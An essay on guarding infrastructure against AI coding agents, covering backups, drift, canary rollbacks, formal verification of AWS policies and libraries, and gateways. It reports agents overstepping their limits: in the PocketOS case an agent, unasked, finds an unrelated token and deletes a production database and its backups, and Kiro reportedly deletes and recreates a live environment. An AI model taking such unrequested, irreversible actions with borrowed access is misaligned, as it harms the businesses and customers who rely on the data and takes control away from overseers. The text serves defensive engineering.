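The last safeguard is a backup that doesn't depend on the database or on Terraform. Grigorev now exports a copy to S3 every night. A separate program restores each night's automated backup to a new database, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to confirm that it works. The restored copy stays available in case production fails. This is much better than assuming that the backups will be there, as he did before. Restoring from a nightly backup can still lose up to a day of data. The most recent backup before the deletion was about 21 hours old.

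Grigorev still keeps everything in one AWS account because he works alone and doesn't want the extra administration. He told Rootly that if he had a team for each service, he would use separate accounts for development and production, which HashiCorp describes as a common arrangement. The extra work is easy to justify for a large company, since an agent with access only to the development account can't delete production, whatever state file it has. Backups should be in their own account for the same reason.

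### Drift and wrong state files

Drift is a difference between the configuration files and the real infrastructure. Suppose the shop has a sale, and an engineer uses AWS's website to raise the number of web servers from four to eight without editing the file. The next Terraform plan will include a reduction to four, even if it was created to correct an unrelated setting. If an agent applies that plan, it will halve the shop's capacity during the sale.

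Teams can check for drift by running `terraform plan` every night on unchanged files. With the `-detailed-exitcode` option, the command returns 0 if it finds no differences and 2 if it finds some, so a script can raise an alarm. Someone then decides whether to update the files or reverse the manual change.

But Terraform looks up only the resources in its state file, so it can't discover anything that the file omits. Suppose DataTalks.Club had a rule that allowed only one production database. Grigorev's first plan would have passed, because the configuration described one database and the empty state file omitted the one already on AWS. Applying the plan would then have created a second.

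A state file that lists the right resources can also contain outdated settings. According to HashiCorp, large users often skip looking up current settings because it takes hundreds of milliseconds per resource and cloud providers limit the number of requests. Suppose the shop promotes a development database to production and changes its label on AWS's website. If the pipeline skips the lookup, the state file still contains the old label, and the pseudocode rule above will allow an agent to delete the database.

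For the most harmful actions, a rule shouldn't depend on the state file alone. According to Open Policy Agent, a policy can also use current data from AWS. Before allowing a deletion, the pipeline could look up the database's current label in AWS and check whether customers have used the database in the past week. Someone else may also change the infrastructure after a plan is approved, so HashiCorp advises checking the final plan again just before applying it.

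### Canary releases and automatic rollback

A change can pass all these checks and still fail when customers use it. A canary release limits the harm by releasing the change to a small share of customers first, and the pipeline can roll back automatically if the new version does worse than the old one. Immutable infrastructure makes this rollback fast, because the old servers are still running.

Suppose 0.1% of the requests to the shop normally fail, and the new version has handled 10,000 requests. If the change did no harm, the pipeline should expect 10 errors. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

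√(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 3.2

A change that doubles the error rate produces about 20 errors, roughly three standard deviations above the expected number. Chance alone would rarely produce that many, so 20 errors is good evidence of a fault.

However, "about 20" means that a version with a doubled error rate will produce fewer than 20 errors nearly half the time. If the pipeline rolls back only at 20 errors or more, it will miss almost half of such faults. A lower threshold catches more of them but also rolls back more sound changes. The table gives the probabilities, assuming that errors occur independently:

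| Requests to the new version | Errors that trigger a rollback | Sound changes rolled back | Doubled error rates caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16 | 4.9% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.3% | 53% |
| 40,000 | 60 | 0.2% | 99% |

A company that releases 20 good changes a day would have about one false rollback a day with the threshold of 16, and about one every two weeks with the threshold of 20. Waiting for 40,000 requests improves both rates but takes four times as long. If the new version gets 1% of the traffic, it handles 10,000 requests only after the shop has handled a million. A large shop might reach that in an hour, but an internal payroll system with a few hundred users might never reach it.

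In return, the doubled error rate causes only about ten extra failures while the new version handles its 10,000 requests. If the shop had moved everyone to the new version at once, the same million requests would have produced about 1,000 extra failures. The pipeline should compare the two versions over the same period, because an outage at the payment provider would raise the error rate of both.

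The comparison detects only faults that affect the measurements, and slow data corruption usually doesn't affect them. Suppose a change drops the cents whenever the shop updates a customer's store credit. Each request succeeds, so the error rate stays at 0.1%, and the pipeline gradually moves every customer to the new version. Three weeks later, an accountant notices that the totals are wrong. Going back to the old code prevents further errors, but the balances in the database remain wrong. Restoring a backup from before the change would correct them but lose three weeks of orders. A canary also doesn't protect anything that both versions share, so a change that deletes the orders database affects every customer at once.

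A nightly restore test like Grigorev's wouldn't reveal the corruption, because a table with wrong balances still has the right number of rows. The shop needs checks on the data itself, such as an hourly query to confirm that each customer's credit equals the amounts added minus the amounts spent, and that no payment's refunds exceed the amount paid. It also needs a permanent log of every addition and purchase, so that a script can recalculate the correct balances without discarding orders placed after the corruption.

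## Proof in place of testing: access policies and 123 verified libraries

Tests, scenarios and canary releases check a limited number of cases, so they can miss a fault in a case that nobody tried. A proof can cover every case.

The shop requires that refunds on a payment of P never total more than P. Suppose the code keeps a balance that starts at P, accepts a refund only if it is no larger than the balance, and then subtracts it. The balance can never fall below zero. The total refunded always equals P minus the balance, so it can never exceed P. This holds for any number of refunds, and it can be proved without running the code.

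Formal verification is this kind of reasoning, written in enough detail for a program to check. It shows that a system has no faults of a specified type, if the system behaves as the proof assumes. The refund argument assumes that the code finishes handling one refund before it starts the next. If two requests can read the balance at the same moment, the argument is still valid but no longer applies to the shop's system.

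### How Amazon checks a change in permissions

AWS applies formal verification to access policies, the rules that determine what each person or program may do to each resource. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, an engine called Zelkova translates policies into logical statements and runs solvers on them. Customers use Zelkova through the IAM Access Analyzer service.

Suppose the shop's returns program reads customers' invoices from S3. Someone asks an agent to tidy the program's policy without changing what the program may do. In simplified form, the agent replaces two lines with one:

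```
old:  allow GetObject on shop-files/invoices-2025/*
      allow GetObject on shop-files/invoices-2026/*

new:  allow GetObject on shop-files/invoices-*
```

`GetObject` means reading a file, and the star matches any text. The new line looks like a harmless abbreviation, and the returns program works as before, so its tests pass. To find out whether the change grants any new access, the solver looks for a request that the new policy allows and the old one denies:

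New(request) and not Old(request)

For these two policies, the request must meet four conditions:

```
the action is GetObject
the file name starts with shop-files/invoices-
the file name does not start with shop-files/invoices-2025/
the file name does not start with shop-files/invoices-2026/
```

Reading `shop-files/invoices-legal/settlement.pdf` meets all four. If the shop keeps its lawyers' bills in that folder, the returns program can now read them. The solver needs only the two policies, not a list of the shop's folders, so it would find a request like this even if the legal folder didn't exist yet.

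If the agent had only deleted the 2025 line, a newly allowed request would need a file name that both starts with `shop-files/invoices-2026/` and doesn't. That is a contradiction whatever the rest of the name is, so the solver can report that no such request exists. Testing names one at a time could never establish this. There are about 141 trillion possible names of ten lower-case letters alone, and testing those at a million a second would take more than four years.

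Real policies also contain deny rules, which override the allow rules. If A₁ to Aₙ are the allow rules and D₁ to Dₘ the deny rules, a policy allows a request x when

(A₁(x) or … or Aₙ(x)) and not (D₁(x) or … or Dₘ(x))

Deleting a deny rule can therefore grant access even if no allow rule changes. The solver would find the newly allowed requests, while a hurried reviewer who sees a line removed might assume the policy has become stricter.

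### Running the check without a person

Whenever a pull request edits a policy, the pipeline can send AWS the old and new versions. The service returns PASS if it detects no new access and FAIL if it does, according to sample code from AWS. The pipeline can merge the change after a PASS. After a FAIL, the agent can narrow the policy and try again, or a person can decide. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) similarly suggests automatically approving policies that meet the company's standards and inspecting the rest more closely. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* notes that in rare cases the service can't fully determine whether a policy grants new access. The service then returns FAIL, so the uncertainty takes someone's time but doesn't let a bad policy through.

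Comparing old and new policies would also stop every change meant to grant access, such as letting the returns program read delivery notes. A team can avoid this by instead comparing the new policy with a reference policy that sets the maximum access such a program may ever have. An agent can then add permissions within that limit without waiting for a person.

Another check determines whether a policy allows any action on a given list. The shop could list the actions that delete a database or change its settings, then use the check to prove that an agent's policy doesn't let the agent delete the orders database or turn off its deletion protection. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer Update* describes later checks for public access and for access to specific critical resources. As with any policy as code, the agent must not be able to edit the reference policy or the list.

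A PASS applies only to the policy that the pipeline submitted, but AWS decides each request by combining several policies, which can belong to the user or program, the resource, or the whole organisation. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) cites a research tool that analyses several types together. A program can also gain access indirectly. If an agent's existing policy lets it edit policies, it can give itself more permissions later. And if an employee moves the lawyers' bills into the 2026 invoice folder, the returns program can read them, but no check runs because no policy has changed.

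Still, this is the clearest case in which an automated check does better than a human reader. A policy is short, with no loops and an exact meaning, and the question about new access is the same for every change. AWS has since built a policy language, Cedar, with such analysis in mind, whereas most programming languages make analysis much harder. *Cedar* (2024) describes how the design balances what people can express against safety, speed and ease of analysis.

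### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Ordinary programs repeat steps an unknown number of times and change data in memory, so a solver usually can't settle questions about a large program by itself. Somebody has to write the proof, and a program called a proof checker then verifies each step.

Proving software correct used to take so much work that few projects attempted it. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts the effort at 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line. Kleppmann expects AI to change this because a model's mistakes do little harm in a proof. The checker rejects an invalid step, and the agent has to try again. Unlike StrongDM's judging model, a proof checker can't share the coding model's blind spots, because it is a small conventional program that applies fixed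 rules.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced the largest demonstration so far. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude write proofs for 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Each library already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to some of the library's functions. Claude instead proved statements about every input up to a fixed size.

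The proofs cover 239 of these test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition in the code that stops the program if it is false. The proofs apply to the compiled program, which is the set of instructions the processor carries out, so they also rule out crashes introduced by a faulty compiler. They assume a RISC-V processor, a particular model of how Linux behaves, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time.

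Using existing fuzz tests meant nobody had to write a new specification for each library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. People could not review that much text, but the proof checker Rocq verifies it for them. They need to read only the statement that Claude proved and the assumptions behind it, which are far shorter.

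Some of the libraries had bugs that made the statement false, so Claude had to fix those bugs before it could prove the statement. OpenNET reports fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory set aside for them, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to take control of a program. The proof for a patched library applies only to the patched version, so a company still running the old version gets no assurance from it. Claude also failed to prove some of its targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

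The work took a few weeks. Even if all 15 people named on the announcement had worked on nothing else for a month, that would be 1.25 person-years for 123 libraries, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. This estimate excludes computing and any earlier work the team relied on, but the saving in human labour is still large.

However, the seL4 proof established much more. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe it as a proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. A compression library that turned every file into an empty one could satisfy Anthropic's no-crash statement. Claude did prove a stronger result for one piece of code, the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib, checking it against the format's published standard. That result is closer to the seL4 proof, and it was possible because a precise standard already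 existed.

### Whether the proved statement is the right one

Like fuzzing, a proof that software won't crash doesn't cover wrong results, such as a delivery fee refunded twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) noted that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

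Even a statement about correct results can guarantee less than it seems to. A post on kirancodes.me examines lean-zip, a compression program with a machine-checked proof. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. But a program that "compressed" each file by copying it unchanged would satisfy the same theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover a damaged file from the internet, because lean-zip's compressor didn't produce it.

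The danger is greater when an agent writes the statement as well as the proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that had to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (it is 45). The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. An agent could similarly prove the shop's refund rule only for payments that are both above and below 100. The checker would accept the proof, although no such payment exists.

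Tolmach and Klaus cite a test of an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into a proof language. The language accepted 89.5% of the agent's statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells verification services and benefits if customers think this work needs experts, though the figures come from other researchers.

Succinct, a company that builds cryptographic software, had a more encouraging experience when its team supervised Claude in verifying the mathematics of a new system. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a mistake in the part that people have to trust, which made one theorem weaker than intended. Claude could have proved only the weak version, but it also proved the stronger one from the team's paper. The team never caught it taking a shortcut. But they found most of the mistakes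 only after building a tool that made the statements easier to audit, so a company that uses proofs should expect to spend its reviewers' time on the statements.

### Whether the model matches the real system

A proof applies to a mathematical model of a program and its surroundings, and the model can be wrong. The risk is clearest when an agent rewrites the program in a proof language. In the 2026 project *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang had agents copy the internals of Python into the proof language Lean. One function counts the items in a range of numbers. The original uses arithmetic that wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, while Lean's ordinary whole numbers have no upper limit. If the copy had used them, the agents could have proved results that are false for the real program when the numbers are very large.

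The agents reproduced the wrapping and tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before they tried to prove anything about it. This was a sensible precaution, but the link between the proof and real Python still depends on testing. By November 2026, the project had covered 16% of Python's internals and produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory, so the project was worthwhile even without a complete proof.

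Without such testing, copies can be poor. In a benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI models' formal descriptions of real systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code. When asked to describe how a particular database keeps its servers in agreement, Claude essentially reproduced the textbook version.

Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by reasoning about the compiled program, but their model of the processor and operating system usually won't match the machine a company uses. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with glibc, the usual Linux version of the basic C library. The proofs use RISC-V and a simpler C library, musl. A company's servers run different instructions compiled from the same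 source code, so the proof is good evidence that the source has no memory errors on the tested paths, but it doesn't prove this for the program running on those servers.

Leip's team at the security company Zellic is working with another group, V12, to close this gap. One sign of the difficulty is that a routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version the team had to analyse. The team has published a proof covering a complete x86 program, but it assumes one specific processor model, that every request to the operating system for memory succeeds, and that nothing outside the program interferes. The proof also doesn't rule out a crash during startup.

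Code that the proof doesn't cover can fail too. The 239 test programs call some functions of each library in certain ways, and the shop's own code may call others, or call the same ones in a different order. Announcements tend to leave such limits unclear. In October 2025, Succinct announced a project to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" in one of its products (the "chips" are software components). In a later technical review, Gunton found that the work had established strong properties for certain parts, and described gaps discovered afterwards. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) argues that anyone who publishes verified code should state exactly what they verified, against which specification and under which assumptions. A company could record the same details for each of its own proofs, along with the code version, since a proof about one compiled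 program doesn't carry over to the next release.

### Which changes suit proof now

Changes to permissions are the best candidates for proof because the check needs no expert and its main question is the same for each change. *CloudSec* (2023) presents a library for building similar checks for other kinds of security policy, so the approach isn't limited to AWS.

Code that reads files from strangers is also a good candidate for proof, because a memory error there can let an attacker in, and "never crashes" is a useful property with an obvious meaning. Most companies will get this benefit by installing patched libraries, since few write their own XML readers.

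Proof can also work for small calculations with clear rules. The shop could put its refund arithmetic in a short function that doesn't touch the database, and have an agent prove that the cap on refunds holds for every sequence. The database would still have to prevent two requests from reading the same balance at once. Proofs about simultaneous events are possible but harder. Since early 2025, Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, has been verifying the parts of its code that it considers riskiest. Its *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports bugs that a review by Claude Opus 4.8 overlooked. Newer models might find them, but for code that moves money, the extra assurance may be worth the effort.

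Proof is poorly suited to much of a company's everyday work. Like the Kitchen Loop, it doesn't suit matters of taste or old systems whose rules nobody has written down. If a change relies on a payment provider, a proof would have to assume that the provider's software behaves as documented, because the company can't inspect it.

Proving code correct is also a poor fit for commands on live systems, because a command can do damage even when the tool running it works as designed. When the agent at DataTalks.Club ran `terraform destroy`, Terraform correctly removed everything in its state file, including the database. A complete proof of Terraform's code would not have prevented this, but a proof that the agent's credentials couldn't delete the database would have.

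## Agents acting outside the checks: PocketOS and Amazon

None of the pipeline's tests, policies or proofs applies to a command that an agent runs directly on a live system. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the general requirement that a system check every attempt to use whatever it protects, which they called complete mediation.

A small gap can matter more than the quality of the checks. If u is the share of harmful changes that bypass the pipeline, and c is the share of the rest that the pipeline stops, then

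share of harmful changes stopped = (1 − u) × c

Suppose agents make a tenth of the online shop's harmful changes by running commands directly on the live system, and the pipeline stops 95% of the others. It then stops 85.5% of all harmful changes. Better tests might raise the 95% to 99%, but the total would reach only 89.1%. Sending every change through the existing pipeline would raise the total to 95%, if the checks worked as well on the commands that had previously bypassed them.

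### How a token for domain names deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its production database with Railway, which hosts software and data for other businesses. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted that database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

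The agent was running in Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When it found that a credential didn't match, it decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a service's data.

To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it may make a request. The agent searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. With it, the agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to control the service. In simplified form, the request was:

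```
authorization: [token]
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

Nothing in the request showed whether the volume belonged to staging or production. Railway's API confirmed that the token was valid and immediately deleted the volume. It was the production volume, and the deletion also removed its backups. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Written instructions had not prevented this. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive actions the user had not requested. Crane calls the reply a confession, but it is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whatever the cause was. The rule the agent quoted was also about Git commands and didn't mention hosting services. Crane's conclusion doesn't depend on whether the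 agent's explanation is accurate, though. He argues that instructions to a model are only advice, so the service that carries out a request has to enforce the limits.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane says every Railway token had full power over the account, and that users had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the difference in scope obvious.

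A narrower token of this kind would have helped if PocketOS had needed it only for staging. But a company also manages the domains of its live service, and the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for production domains could probably still have deleted the production volume, so Crane's demand for tokens that also restrict the type of action is reasonable.

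### The recovery and the 48-hour delay

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, so PocketOS restored it. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On Monday, he wrote that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

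Railway had separate "disaster backups" at another site, so PocketOS's data survived. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request had also triggered the deletion of the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable to the customer. For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

Other companies shouldn't count on the same outcome. Crane's post got more than 6.8 million views (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Another Railway customer lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did, and asked in the support forum whether any copy remained. A Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026).

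The employee also said that Railway let customers reverse a deletion within 48 hours, but only if they had made it on the website. Extending that safeguard to the interface that programs use would have spared PocketOS a weekend of uncertainty. Leaving it out may have seemed sensible before agents arrived, because a person might click the wrong button, whereas a script usually contains a command that a programmer wrote and tested in advance. An agent uses the same interface as a script but decides for itself what to send.

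Delayed deletion is simple. In an earlier engineering post, Abdelwahab described a program that records when a volume is due for deletion, marks it as scheduled and waits. If the customer cancels before then, the volume stays. In the week of the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and began delaying backup deletions too. By August, it was also emailing customers a link to restore the volume, according to a support reply in meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. The email is useful because it tells a person about the deletion even if an agent requested it.

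But the delay helps only if somebody notices in time. PocketOS noticed within minutes because its customers use the database constantly. If an agent deletes an archive on a Friday afternoon and nobody checks email until Monday, a 48-hour delay will have expired on Sunday. A company could choose a longer delay for data that people rarely use. It also needs to make sure the agent can't use its credential to cancel the delay or delete the data immediately.

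Delaying deletion also has drawbacks, though they are small compared with losing a database. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer complained that a deleted volume still counted towards the account's storage limit, so the customer couldn't install a replacement for up to 48 hours. The customer who opened the August thread saw the deleted volume still listed, concluded that the command had failed, and ran it repeatedly. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful way to delete the volume, so the API should report clearly that a deletion is pending.

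### What is agreed about the AWS Cost Explorer outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, the Amazon coding agent described earlier, had caused an outage at AWS two months before. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. GeekWire covered both versions, which differ mainly in what they treat as the cause:

| Question | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed? | An AWS system, for 13 hours in mid-December | AWS Cost Explorer, briefly, in one of 39 regions |
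| What did Kiro do? | It decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | Amazon's rebuttal does not address this |
| What was the cause? | Engineers let the agent act without intervening | A user error: a role with misconfigured permissions |
| Was there a second outage involving AI? | Yes | Not at AWS, but there was an event elsewhere in Amazon |

Cost Explorer lets customers see what they are spending on AWS. Both sides agree that an AWS service had a problem in December and that it was not a major outage. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the two outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and that computing, storage and databases had kept working.

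The two explanations are compatible. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. If an engineer's role allowed deletion of the environment, and Kiro was working with that role, then both the permissions and the agent's decision contributed to the outage. Amazon argues, correctly, that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. The agent still matters, because an agent looking for the quickest repair may soon use a permission to delete that an engineer might hold for years without using.

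An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before every action unless the user changes the setting, and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". The spokesperson attributed the problem to access control rather than AI autonomy. This leaves open whether the engineer had turned the requests off or had approved the deletion. Other companies would need different remedies for the two cases.

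Amazon's one specific remedy was "mandatory peer review for production access". This suggests the engineer could use the role without a colleague's approval. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not explained who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents.

### Amazon's retail website and the outdated wiki

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week. In the worst, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the internal documents that the Financial Times and CNBC obtained. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, had turned a regular weekly meeting into a detailed review of the outages. One document for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents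 going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed that reference before the meeting.

Treadwell wrote that Amazon had not yet fully worked out its safeguards for generative AI and that it planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site. The note also required junior and mid-level engineers to get approval from a more senior engineer for AI-assisted changes, according to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

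Amazon disputed much of this in a public reply. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the incident to user error and said its systems had allowed the error "to have broader impact than it should have". It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

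NDTV, citing documents seen by Business Insider, reported that Amazon introduced a 90-day "code safety reset" for its most critical systems, covering 335 that directly affect shoppers. Engineers reportedly had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. These requirements are consistent with Amazon's denial if they applied to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The reported rule on senior approval contradicts the denial. Perhaps Treadwell proposed that rule and Amazon dropped it, since the meeting document changed in other ways, but no published evidence confirms this or rules it out.

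By November, Amazon had revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much they use AI, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*. The revision changes engineers' incentives but doesn't restrict any change to production.

If Amazon's account is right, a rule that applied only to AI-written code would have missed the wiki incident, because an engineer made the change, acting on an AI tool's mistake. To catch such errors, a company has to check changes according to the damage they could do, whether a person or an agent wrote them. The incident also illustrates the oracle problem, since a tool that tested the engineer's change against the same wiki would have approved it.

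### Whether human review would have prevented the failures

Code review wouldn't have prevented the PocketOS deletion because the agent didn't propose any code. A person could have stopped it only if something had paused the request and asked for approval. Even then, the request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, so if the agent had described it as a staging volume, a busy programmer might well have agreed, as Grigorev did when an agent proposed `terraform destroy` at DataTalks.Club.

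Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. This would be a much better form of review if the service wrote the message. Railway's records show which environment a volume belongs to, so Railway could have told Crane that the agent was about to delete PocketOS's production data. Crane would then have based his decision on Railway's records instead of the agent's guess. Deleting a production database is also rare enough that such messages wouldn't become routine.

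If the Financial Times's account is right, a second engineer would have had a good chance of preventing the Cost Explorer outage. A colleague wouldn't need to read any code to be alarmed by a plan to "delete and recreate the environment" of a live service. Amazon's remedy may not provide that check, though, because it requires review of production access. A colleague could approve the access before the agent chooses its commands, and then nobody would review the deletion.

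Removing the permission to delete would have stopped the agent even if nobody was paying attention. In *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production at all. That is a reasonable default, but most companies would need to allow temporary access in emergencies, when someone may have to repair a live system quickly.

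In the retail incident, there was already a person between the AI tool and the website, and that person accepted the tool's advice. Another reviewer would have helped only if they had known that the wiki was out of date. Amazon's remark about the "broader impact" suggests a more dependable remedy, which is to limit how far a single mistake can spread, for example with a staged rollout.

There is less evidence about the six-hour outage. TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* (2026) attributes it to a faulty code deployment, and Amazon has not published a technical account. Two reviewers might have found the fault, or both might have approved the deployment. Reviewing every change to 335 systems twice also takes a lot of engineers' time, which may be why Amazon limited the requirement to 90 days.

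### Closing the other routes to production

A company that approves changes automatically should first make sure agents can't reach production any other way. The most important principle is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder also described in 1975. Every person or program should have only the permissions its task requires. For PocketOS, this would have meant a token that could only add and remove domains. The agent could still have found the token and sent the same request, but Railway would have refused it.

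Least privilege is hard to maintain because nobody knows in advance exactly what an agent will need. A team that gives an agent too few permissions will be interrupted, and after a few interruptions someone will be tempted to grant everything. A company can reduce this temptation by starting with read-only access, recording which requests fail, and adding the permissions the agent turns out to need. A program can grant the harmless ones, such as permission to read a staging log, while a person decides whether to allow deletions.

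Short-lived credentials limit how long a forgotten token is dangerous. Suppose PocketOS changed its domains once a week, each time using a new token that expired after an hour. A copy left in a file would work for one hour out of the week's 168, whereas the real token worked all the time. Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens and keeps none on the user's disk. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. Expiry offers no protection if the agent can request a new token whenever the old one expires, so a person or a separate program has to decide when to issue one.

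Abdelwahab also claims, too strongly, that agents can't "go rogue" through this connection because it offers only a fixed set of tools. If one of the tools can delete a volume, an agent can use it on the wrong volume. And if an old account-wide token is still in a file, the agent can ignore the new connection and call the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did when it bypassed the website. A company that adopts a safer connection also has to cancel the old credentials.

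Separate environments should keep a mistake in staging from affecting customers. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token worked in both staging and production, so permissions didn't separate the two. A company can test its own separation by logging in with an agent's staging credentials and trying to read a harmless file in production, which should fail if the environments are separate. The test should run on the machine where the agent works, since the agent can use any credential it finds there.

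A pipeline can approve more changes automatically when permissions are narrow and deletion is delayed, because a wrong decision does less damage. If an agent can delete only staging volumes, and the company can restore them for two days, a program can approve those deletions. The same program shouldn't approve an irreversible deletion of customers' orders, even if its checks are equally accurate in both cases. Delayed deletion doesn't help if an agent emails customers' records to a stranger. Nobody can recall the email, so the company has to prevent it in advance.

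### Gateways that check each action

Some actions can't go through a pull request. An agent that answers customers may have to issue hundreds of refunds a day, each a direct command on a live system. One option is to send every command through a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that checks each request against written rules. AWS sells one as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. According to AWS, once a company attaches rules, the gateway blocks every request that they don't explicitly allow. The company writes the rules in a language called Cedar, so a solver can analyse them.

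The online shop could enforce its cap on refunds this way. Even if the agent misreads a customer's message or follows a malicious instruction hidden in it, the gateway will reject a refund of 120 on a payment of 100. But it will allow a refund of 60 that the customer isn't entitled to.

Checking requests one at a time also misses harm that comes from combining them. Suppose the shop's agent may look up customers' addresses and may post messages to a channel that outside contractors can read. Each action is permitted, but together they leak the addresses. *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which covers Microsoft's free toolkit for governing agents, acknowledges that the toolkit can block a forbidden deletion but doesn't connect individually allowed actions that add up to an attack.

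AWS Greenlight, which Amazon released as a preview on 1 December 2026, is meant to cover such combinations and is a direct alternative to human approval. Wheatley (2026) explains in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that most businesses have a person review an agent's critical decisions, and many find that the waiting defeats the purpose of automation. With Greenlight, a company describes its rules in ordinary language, a model drafts formal versions, and a solver checks them before they take effect. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says that the solver considers every order in which an agent could call its tools and looks for one that breaks a rule. A rule can also depend on what happened earlier in the task, so the shop could forbid posts to the contractors' channel once the agent has read an address.

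The guarantee depends on the tools and the rules. Dickson notes that the analysis assumes each tool accurately reports what it has done. If an identity check wrongly reports that a stranger is the account holder, the agent can follow every rule and still send the stranger a refund. As with Kiro's analysis of requirements, the solver also can't check whether the rules are what the company wants.

Greenlight can block any network address that the company hasn't approved, so it might have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but only if all of the agent's network traffic had gone through it. According to Dickson's description of AWS's documentation, the permission check covers the gateway a customer names and doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach another one, so somebody still has to look for other routes.

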